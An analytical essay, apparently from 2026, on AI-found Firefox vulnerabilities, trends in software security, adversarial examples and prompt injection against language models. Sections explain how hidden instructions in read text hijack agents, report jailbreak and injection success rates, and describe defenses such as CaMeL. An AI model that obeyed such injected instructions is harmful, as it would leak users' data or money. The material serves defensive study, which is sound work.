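| Firefox 150 | April 21, 2026 | 41 | Grouped | Cybersecurity Help |
| Firefox 151 | May 19 | 31 | Grouped | Cybersecurity Help |
| Firefox 152 | June 16 | 42 | Grouped | Cybersecurity Help |
| Firefox 153 | July 21 | 63 | Grouped | Mozilla |
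| Firefox 154 | August 18 | 58 | Grouped | Mozilla |
| Firefox 155 | September 1 | 29 | Grouped | Mozilla |
| Firefox 157 | Late September | 76 | Unclear | Antipov |
| Firefox 159 | October 27 | 167 | Separate | Tamindir |
| Firefox 160 | November 10 | More than 100 | Separate | Mynavi News |

Much of the jump from 29 to 167 may therefore come from the new way of counting. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warns that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves. Mozilla has also released a new version every two weeks since September, instead of every four.

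The 167 separate entries in Firefox 159 are easier to compare with the 423 fixes in April. At 167 every two weeks, Mozilla would fix about 360 flaws a month. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of bug, and the rate may have been lower in November. Still, more than six months of searching with AI had evidently not found every flaw.

### Finding a flaw and reproducing it

Before 2026, many open-source developers considered AI bug reports a nuisance. Anyone could ask a model to find a flaw and submit the answer within minutes, while a developer might need hours to find out it was wrong. Mozilla's early trials, in which models such as GPT-4 read the code without running it, produced too many false alarms to be practical.

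In the newer system, the model has to demonstrate the flaw. A program called a harness directs the model to one source file and lets it run tests. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and writes a test case, such as a web page, that should trigger the flaw. If the test doesn't trigger it, the model can revise its guess or drop it. Mozilla runs many of these searches in parallel on temporary virtual machines.

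One of the flaws was in how Firefox handled HTML tables. A table cell can span several rows, and Firefox stores the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535. Firefox normally limits the number to fit, but the special value 0, which extends a cell to the last row, bypassed the limit. A short test case that added more than 65,535 rows therefore made the field overflow. Fuzzers had missed this for years, probably because they rarely combined that value with so many rows.

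Many of the flaws are harmless by themselves. Firefox displays websites in a sandboxed process, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. To look for escapes, Mozilla lets the model change the code of the sandboxed process, as if an attacker already controlled it. Such an escape is useful only to someone who also has the first flaw. Mozilla rated none of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 critical, a label it reserves for flaws that let an attacker run code and install software during normal browsing.

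People still have to remove duplicates, judge how serious each flaw is, and write and review the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to this effort.

The need for a test case probably also affects which flaws the search finds. A memory error often makes the program fail visibly, while a program with a missing permission check may seem to work normally. Use-after-free, a type of memory error, accounted for 97 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, and for 77 of the 108 rated high. These shares may partly reflect how easy such errors are to confirm.

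### Two old bugs and a closed escape route

Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports earlier than it normally would. One 15-year-old flaw involved the `<legend>` element, which labels a group of form fields. The model triggered the flaw by combining rare conditions in distant parts of the browser.

Another bug was 20 years old and affected XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. While Firefox was using an entry in a table, a nested call could make it reorganize the table and free the old memory. The code that had been using the entry would then follow its pointer into the freed memory, a mistake that safe Rust prevents.

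The logs also contained many failed attacks. In JavaScript, objects inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes. If an attacker can change a prototype used by the privileged part of the browser, code there may inherit the attacker's values. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox this way several times in recent years. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default, so that code could no longer change them, instead of fixing each case. The model tried to change prototypes many times, and the freeze stopped it.

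Mozilla chose this example itself and doesn't say how many attempts were made, but it is still good evidence for eliminating a class of vulnerability where possible. In other parts of Firefox, the same kind of search found hundreds of flaws after decades of patching, including several high-severity ones in XSLT.

### Are the flaws finite?

Mozilla concluded from the search that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Its developers haven't seen AI find a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and they think this is because people designed Firefox in modules they can understand. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to protect everything. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people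 to understand, and that the difficulty of finding bugs might then grow as fast as the tools improve.

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) claim to prove that software vulnerabilities are infinite. They wrote a C program called the Vulnerability Factory, which starts with 11 flaws. Each time it runs, it writes a new module containing five more, so there are 11 + 5k flaws after k runs, and the total grows without limit. They argue that each flaw would qualify for its own CVE because the modules are separate components that can be fixed independently.

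The proof is consistent with Mozilla's claim. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos state that a particular program need not have infinitely many flaws, and that people may be able to find and fix every flaw in a well-engineered one. Their result concerns all software, including code that nobody has written yet, while Mozilla is talking only about Firefox. Any single version of Firefox has a limited amount of code in which programmers could have made mistakes.

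Neither claim shows whether Firefox has few enough flaws left to remove them all at a reasonable cost. Older research, as Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos summarize it, is mixed. Rescorla found that people discovered flaws in two web servers at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that a very large number remained. Ozment and Schechter found that reports of flaws already in OpenBSD when their study began declined over seven and a half years. That suggests old code does improve, though new code can keep adding flaws.

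New flaws are a problem for Firefox too. Mozilla maintains a long-term branch based on July's Firefox 153, which gets security fixes but few new features. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, and the long-term branch fixed 145 the same day, according to Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*. Some of the difference may be minor fixes that Mozilla didn't carry over, but some is probably flaws in code added since July.

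The made-up program from the beginning gains 100 overflows a year and stays at 1,000 because programmers fix a tenth of them each year. If AI helped them fix half each year, the total would fall toward 200. Better searching can greatly reduce the number of flaws, but as long as people keep adding them, it can't keep that number at zero unless it catches every new flaw before release.

Defenders also have to get fixes to users before attackers exploit the flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders if they can do this quickly. A published fix shows attackers which code was wrong, and AI can help them use it to build an attack. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, describes a laboratory test in which the research group Epoch AI asked the model GLM 5.3 to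 build attacks from information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model compromised six versions by combining several flaws. Mozilla now plans to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of defense at the same time, so that an attacker who learns about one flaw gets less help finding the next.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many flaws a program contains. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and another team, searching the same version independently, finds 150. They have 60 in common. The second team found 60 of the first team's 200, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws, its 150 imply a total of 500. In general, the estimate is:

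N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number that both teams found. Together the teams found 290 different flaws, so about 210 would remain.

This works only if the first team's flaws were no easier for the second team to find than the rest. Usually they are easier, because two searches tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws, 500 of which neither team can find. If the teams independently find 40 percent and 30 percent of the other 500, they again find 200 and 150, with 60 in common. The estimate is again 500, because the flaws that neither team could find don't affect these counts.

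GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws after Mozilla had already searched with several generations of earlier models, which suggests that those models had blind spots of this kind. But some of the flaws may have been in newer code, and OpenAI may have searched longer.

If two teams look in different places, the estimate can instead be too high. In Firefox 159, Mozilla's staff reported 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes, while OpenAI reported none. Teams that divide the work like this will find few of the same flaws even if hardly any are left.

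The published Firefox figures can't give a usable estimate because Mozilla fixes many of the flaws before the next search, and a later model can't find them again. Researchers would have to run two models on the same old version and compare the results. Comparing a model with human experts or a fuzzer might be better, since different methods are less likely to miss the same flaws.

### What old bugs do to lifetime estimates

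Estimates of vulnerability lifetimes also miss undiscovered flaws. A study in 2020, for example, could not have included the 20-year-old XSLT flaw.

Suppose programmers wrote 100 flaws in 2006. They fixed 80 of them after three years on average, and AI found the other 20 in 2026. A study in 2016 would have counted only the first 80 and put the mean lifetime at three years, but the mean for all 100 is 6.4 years. The mean of 4.1 years found by Alexopoulos and colleagues is therefore probably lower than the mean for all flaws, though nobody knows by how much. A RAND study cited by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos put the average lifespan of zero-days at 6.9 years. Someone had already found those flaws and kept them secret, so the figure shows how long a flaw can go unnoticed by everyone else.

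The Firefox data gives a rough idea of how old the newly found flaws are. Mozilla still maintains a branch based on Firefox 115, from July 2023, and fixed 80 flaws in it on the day it released Firefox 159. If all 80 were among the 167, about 48 percent of the flaws were more than three years old. With a mean lifetime of 4.1 years, the exponential model predicts about 45 percent. So the flaws Mozilla fixed in October 2026 were probably not much older, on the whole, than those people found before AI, and the 20-year-old bug was unusual. But Mozilla may have left some minor fixes out of the old branch, and even a perfect match would not be evidence about flaws that are still undiscovered.

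AI searches could also raise the average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a future year by uncovering old ones, or lower it by catching new ones within weeks. The average could rise even as new flaws get fixed faster. Researchers could separate the two effects by grouping flaws by the year they entered the code, although the figures for recent years would stay incomplete for a long time.

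## Adversarial examples and prompt injection in AI models

Each flaw that AI found in Firefox was in particular lines of code, which a programmer could correct. Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and nobody can point to the few that are wrong. Two classes of vulnerability in these models are recent enough to trace from the start. Researchers described adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013, and prompt injection in language models got its name in 2022.

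### How a small change misleads a classifier

An image classifier uses the color values of an image's pixels to calculate a score for each possible label, such as "dog" or "truck", and outputs the label with the highest score. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a classifier output a different label by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

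A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation, that many tiny changes add up. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 color values, and the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of them, with weights that all have the same size w but differ in sign. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 3,072εw. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × εw, or about 55εw. The attacker's change therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size, so a classifier that correctly labels grainy photos can still fail. Real classifiers are not simple sums, but they often behave roughly like one when the changes are this small.

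### Thirteen years of defenses

The public leaderboard RobustBench compares defenses on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photos in ten categories. The attacker may change each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried on it. These are some of the entries as of April 2026:

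| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model overall, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The most successful defense is adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the model during training and teach it the right labels for them. Most published defenses failed once attackers adapted to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers broke 13 defenses whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

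Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points from 2018 to 2020 but by only 8 points over the next four years, even though the best model trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. Attackers can still make that model misclassify about a fifth of the images, in addition to the 6 percent it gets wrong without an attack. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, the best robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is 42.66 percent, with an ordinary accuracy of 75.22 percent.

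The defense also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all of 186 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Bunzel ranks a different CIFAR-10 model first, with a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent under a standard set of attacks, but RobustBench had already corrected that figure to 73.10 percent because of a stronger attack.

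A mathematical proof would protect a model from such corrections. One model on the leaderboard, from 2020, comes with a proof that, for 32.24 percent of the test images, no permitted change can make it give the wrong label. But it labels only 44.73 percent of unaltered test images correctly. As usual, the specification also falls short of what people want. They want a classifier that no misleading picture can fool, but the proof covers only changes of up to 8 steps per color value, and an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can exceed that limit.

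### Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. When a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page. Special markers can show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give their instructions and the user's request priority over the page. But the model processes all the tokens in the same way, and it can't summarize the page unless the page influences its predictions. Nothing guarantees that the page will influence only the content of the summary and not what the model does next.

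In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions for the model into text that it will read. A job applicant might use a hidden sentence in a CV to tell the employer's screening system to approve it. The possible damage depends on what the model can do. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email or a bank account, could send the attacker private documents or money.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a parameterized query stops a database from ever reading a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it has no separate step for reading commands. Filters and training can make a model less likely to obey the wrong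 text, but they try to add a distinction between commands and other text that the underlying technology does not make. He concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that acts for others with its own privileges and that an attacker can trick into misusing them. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker may take control of the model, and use ordinary software to limit what it can do. For example, while the model processes a stranger's email, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, he advises against using a language model for the task.

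I find this argument convincing about the model itself. Researchers have built a defense called StruQ, but it trains the model to ignore instructions in the data, so the separation is learned and can fail. The argument does not, however, rule out a reliable separation in the software around the model. It also overstates how complete the older remedies were. When operating systems stopped running instructions from a buffer, attackers chained together code already in the program.

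### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on attempted injections so that it learns to stick to the user's request. Many also add safeguards around the model, such as filters that scan incoming text. In its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, Anthropic reports how often attacks still succeed. The figures below come from cards published in 2026, as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

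| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Web browser | 31.5% per attempt, 0.5% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
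| Claude Opus 5, July | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |

Training seems to help. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7 percent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9 percent against Claude Mythos Preview. But these are the developer's own tests, and other developers publish less. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

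A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the last figure would be 99 percent, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

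If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 environments with its safeguards on and extended thinking off, so the improvement may be smaller than the fall from 31.5 percent suggests.

Filters can look more effective than they are if they are tested only against fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses against a standard set of fixed attacks, then against attacks that another AI model rewrote over six rounds. A filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28 percent of the rewritten ones. It also removed harmless text that the agent needed.

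### Restricting what untrusted text can do

The alternative is to design the agent so that a fooled model can do less harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes an early design by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two models. One plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. The other reads the text but has no tools and can only return values.

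Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) refines this design. One of its developers is Christoph Kern, who had worked on Google's interfaces designed to prevent web injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email.

1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that opens the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
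2. The reading model extracts the two numbers. If the email also asks for copies of the user's messages, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step.
3. The system records that the account number came from an email. Before the payment, ordinary software checks this record against a policy, which might require the user to confirm the account.

The first two steps resemble a parameterized query because the task's structure is fixed before the untrusted text arrives. The third step is necessary because a false account number can do harm without changing that structure, just as a buffer overflow can change a login variable without redirecting the program.

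When Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on simulated banking, travel and office-chat tasks, at most 1.8 percent of attacks succeeded with any of five models, even after the attacks had been adapted. However, the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack fell from 70.2 to 40.4 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 63.2 to 28.1 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Haiku's users would have gained little security, because by my calculation from the detailed results, only about 2 percent of the adapted attacks worked on it without any defense. The benefit was much larger for GPT-4o-mini, where CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 52.4 percent to zero. An independent comparison would be useful, because the researchers also have a competing design, ROPE, which they report lowers task completion by at most 7 percentage points.

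Microsoft's FIDES tracks the origin of data in a similar way, but it hides data from the planning model only when reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that FIDES stopped every attack in the same family of tests when they gave it suitable policies. Its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent, but they measured this with the policy checks switched off, so the figure leaves out the effect of enforcing the policies.

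Better engineering can probably reduce these drawbacks but not remove them. A surname never needs to act as a database command, so a parameterized query removes no useful function. But a user may well ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list stored on a website, and then the agent has to take instructions from the website. A secure design must refuse some of these tasks, ask the user to approve each action, or make an exception. Garby notes that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions.

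### Is safety fine-tuning like patching?

Safety fine-tuning is additional training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare it to patching software in an arms race. They liken prompt injection to memory corruption, because in both cases a system fails to separate an outsider's data from its own instructions. They also compare the search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, to the search for zero-days. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled designs.

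Parts of this comparison hold up well. Attacks are often much easier to develop than defenses, and safety added late leaves gaps. In one of their examples, GPT-4o refused a request in English and in Japanese but answered a version that involved both languages. A simple phrase telling OpenAI's models to disregard their instructions worked for 22 months, until July 2024. But their examples all date from 2024 or earlier, and the falling rates in the 2026 system cards suggest that training can do more than block known attacks one by one.

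A patch to the paint program changes a line or two and, if correct, stops that overflow for every picture. Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the model's behavior on a huge range of inputs at once. It may stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests, and it doesn't guarantee protection even against the attack it was meant to stop.

The comparison with memory safety is weaker for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker and the user are usually different people, so a system like CaMeL can enforce a boundary between them. In a jailbreak, the attacker is often the user, whose instructions the system is supposed to follow. Separating data from instructions does not stop a user who disguises a dangerous request.

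Their account of security history is also too bleak in places. They attribute about 70 percent of "all vulnerabilities" to memory errors, but that figure applies only to certain products. They write that no defense for memory-unsafe languages has ever withstood further scrutiny by attackers, but such defenses did make attacks far harder. They also say that some 9,000 papers produced no satisfactory long-term defense for image classifiers. "Satisfactory" is a fair standard, but the adversarially trained model from 2018 still classifies 44 percent of images correctly under attack, while an undefended model classifies none correctly.

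Williams-King and colleagues hope that future AI systems will have mathematical guarantees, perhaps with simple software that checks a proof before the system acts. They acknowledge that the most important conditions involve things like human intentions, which are hard to define formally. Memory safety was easier in this respect, because a compiler can check whether a write stays inside its buffer without a definition of human intentions.

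## Whether software security is improving

Android's memory errors fell sharply after 2019, while Firefox's developers were still fixing more than a hundred flaws per release in late 2026. Neither case shows whether software in general is getting more secure. The most obvious measure, the number of CVEs published each year, looks alarming. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on November 18 that the year's total had passed 100,000, roughly double the total for all of 2025. In June, the international security association FIRST had expected about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

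### What a CVE count measures

The number of CVEs depends heavily on how hard people search. One update to Chrome in the summer of 2026 fixed 433 security bugs, while a similar update a year earlier fixed 11, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google's staff reported 401 of the 433. They found more because Google had better AI models and invested more in using them, not because Chrome had become 39 times less secure in a year.

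In June, 21 organizations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical CVEs, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to an Epoch AI count cited in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026). Most of these flaws were probably already in the software, so the increase mainly reflects better searching.

The total number of flaws also grows with the amount of software. If the world's code doubles and the number of flaws per line falls by a quarter, the total still rises by 50 percent.

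Finally, the total depends on the rules for issuing CVEs. Changes in these rules explain the Linux kernel's tenfold rise in CVEs after February 2024 and probably much of the recent growth in Firefox's advisories. GitHub and VulnCheck have also raised the 2026 total by adding old flaws to their records. But the count omits most flaws in cloud services, as ITPro notes.

### Studies that followed old code

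A better test is to follow one version of a program over time. After release, a version gains no new flaws except those that patches add. If the flaws are running out, people should find fewer each year.

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* used a US government database from May 2003 to test whether people find fewer flaws in software as it ages. It counted the flaws found in each quarter after the release of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws in total), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). The trend lines for all but Windows sloped downward, but the counts varied so much that chance could explain the slopes. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they had entered the code. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the one from 1999 showed a clear decline. He claimed only that he could not rule out a constant discovery rate,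 though people often summarize the paper as finding one.

He used the result to question whether researchers should disclose the flaws they find. Disclosure lets owners patch their machines, but it also tells attackers how to break into the machines that remain unpatched. Let C_pub be the harm from these public attacks, C_priv the harm from secret attacks if criminals find the flaw first, and p the chance that they find it. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if:

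p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as public ones, disclosing a flaw reduces expected harm only when the chance that criminals would find it themselves is above 80 percent. That chance is far lower if a program contains a practically endless supply of flaws.

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion. The study covered 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD in the seven and a half years after version 2.3 was released in May 1998, and traced each one through the source code to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. If the underlying rate of reports had been constant, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 times.

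The improvement was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws they eventually reported. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about a third of the flaws in version 2.3 were still undiscovered at the end of the study. The estimate is rough, because only one of the seven models they tried fit the data well enough. Old code also remained important, because at least 61 percent of the lines in the final version had not changed since 1998.

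The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla had only about three years of data for FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0. When Ozment and Schechter applied one of his statistical tests to OpenBSD, the decline became significant only by the end of the sixth year, so he could easily have missed a similar decline in FreeBSD and Red Hat. This explanation doesn't work for Windows NT and Solaris, for which he had about seven years of data. Their supply of flaws may have shrunk more slowly than OpenBSD's, or more people may have started looking for flaws in them.

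Ozment and Schechter also criticized Rescorla's database for often omitting older versions that a flaw affected. The weakness is real, but it probably doesn't explain his result. These omissions make old versions appear to have fewer flaws late in their lives, so they should have created a false decline rather than hidden a real one.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, covering 263 vulnerabilities over 22 years, and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. They estimated when each flaw was introduced by tracing the history of the lines its patch changed. The number of known flaws per line fell in both products, but in newly added code it fluctuated without clearly improving. They concluded that both products were becoming more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer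 code than their predecessors.

Part of this decline would appear even if nothing had improved, because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent versions. Suppose every version has the same number of flaws per line, and each flaw lasts 4.1 years on average, the mean lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues found. By the end of the study, people would know about 70 percent of the flaws in a version released five years earlier, but only 22 percent of those in a version released one year earlier. The newer version would therefore appear to have less than a third as many flaws per line as the older one.

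Shi and colleagues warn that the last few versions they studied may contain undiscovered flaws. This is a bigger problem for Firefox, which has nine years of data and many flaws found since, than for OpenBSD, which has 22 years of data. The evidence that well-maintained old code improves is therefore good for OpenBSD but weaker for Firefox.

### How many flaws attackers use

If software were becoming more secure, attackers making the same effort should find fewer flaws they can exploit. The number of vulnerabilities known to be exploited is therefore a better measure of danger than the number disclosed. But three organizations that count exploited vulnerabilities disagree about 2026.

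| Organization | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Exploited flaws, apparently only those disclosed in the same period | 10.5 a month | 18 a month, January to August |
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age with the first evidence of exploitation | About 74 a month | About 83 a month, January to June |
| CISA | Flaws on its official list | No monthly figure available | No rise by July |

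Exploitation rose by about 70 percent in Google's count, 12 percent in VulnCheck's and not at all in CISA's. The Google figures come from Infosecurity Magazine (2026), which also reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 884 flaws in 2025, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 in the following six months. The VulnCheck rates are averages over those periods.

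CISA's list is the least complete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against real, vulnerable machines that it runs as decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck's count is also incomplete, because it covers only flaws that have a CVE. The count rose a lot from 2024 on, which VulnCheck links to three security companies that had begun to assign many more CVEs to flaws in WordPress plugins. Attackers may have exploited just as many plugins before then.

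The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even when the danger does not. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. In that last period, exploited flaws rose by 10 percent over the previous half-year, but the ratio fell because CVEs rose by 45 percent. Finding and fixing more harmless bugs lowers the ratio without making customers any safer from the bugs that criminals are using.

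Flaws found by AI don't seem to be unusually dangerous so far. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of them and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same rate as for all flaws. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Many of the flaws were also new, so attackers had little time to use them. Some are serious, though. After an AI system found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, one group exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more groups soon followed.

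### Zero-days

Better software should make zero-day attacks rarer. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The monthly average rose to 11 in the first eight months of 2026, with 22 in August alone. At that rate, the year would end with about 130, well above the previous record.

Even an accurate count of zero-days can rise because security has improved. Suppose attackers once needed one flaw to take over a phone and now need three. Ten different attacks would once have required 10 zero-days and would now require 30, although phones have become harder to attack. Charrier and colleagues think this is one reason that mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Researchers had also become better at identifying every flaw used in an attack.

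A falling count of zero-days is ambiguous too. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days in 2025, far less than in 2021 and 2022. The analysts take this as a sign that browser protections work, but they also believe attackers have become better at hiding. The details of the attacks support the first explanation. None of the browser sandbox escapes they examined in 2025 used a general flaw in the sandbox. The attackers had to go through the operating system or graphics hardware of particular devices.

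### Time to exploitation

Two security companies report that attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner, which is the opposite of what we would expect if software were becoming harder to attack. VulnCheck reports that the median time between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. According to Business Standard, Recorded Future puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72 hours a year earlier. The two companies must be measuring very different groups of flaws.

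VulnCheck's more detailed figures make the drop in its median less dramatic. In 2025, 38 percent of newly exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation before publication or within a month after it, compared with 39 percent in the first half of 2026. The median fell mainly because the share of flaws more than a year old fell from 36 to 30 percent. These figures are little evidence that attackers have become faster in the first month, when owners are under the most pressure to patch.

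Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts attribute the growth in exploitation mostly to flaws that are already public, rather than to new zero-days. The analysts suspect that attackers use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch fixed. In Rescorla's formula, this raises C_pub, the harm after disclosure. But AI also raises p, because criminals with a similar model can search the same code and may well find the same flaw. Keeping quiet about a flaw is therefore riskier than it was in 2004, and so is leaving a machine unpatched.

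### Prices and losses

The price of an exploit should rise when a product becomes harder to attack, because finding and combining the flaws takes more time. The exploit broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a remote attack on iPhones in 2015 and $2 million in 2019. In 2024 a competitor, Crowdfense, advertised between $5 million and $7 million. These were offers, not recorded sales, and the later ones added the requirement that the attack work without any action by the victim.

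Growing demand would also raise exploit prices, even if phones had not become more secure. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. Longer exploit chains, however, are independent evidence that building exploits has become harder, so the added difficulty probably explains part of the price increase.

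Losses matter most to victims, but they are the least informative measure of software security. Americans reported $3.5 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2019 and $16.6 billion in 2024. The largest category in 2024 was investment scams, which don't require exploiting a software vulnerability. Losses also grow as people move more of their money and records online. And a single software flaw, such as the one in MOVEit, can affect thousands of organizations, so a year's total may depend as much on luck as on the average quality of code.

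### Hardened products and the rest

The evidence of improvement is strongest for a few products whose makers spend heavily on security, such as leading browsers and phones. Attacking them usually takes more flaws and more skill than it did 15 years ago, although intelligence services and surveillance companies can still pay for such attacks.

The evidence for other software is much less encouraging. In 2025, 43 of the 90 zero-days were in products for businesses, the highest number and share so far. About half of these were in security and networking products, including devices meant to keep attackers out of a company's network. Common causes were missing checks on input and incomplete checks on what a user may do. Memory errors made up about 35 percent of all zero-days that year, roughly half the share in the older counts cited earlier. This is partly because an attacker who can inject a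 command into a security or networking device doesn't need to corrupt its memory. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 were in systems for building websites, mostly in WordPress plugins.

These products may not have become worse. Attackers may have moved to them because browsers became harder to attack, and each flaw in these products gives access to more victims as more companies use them. An average across all software would hide this shift, and nobody has a good sample from which to calculate that average.

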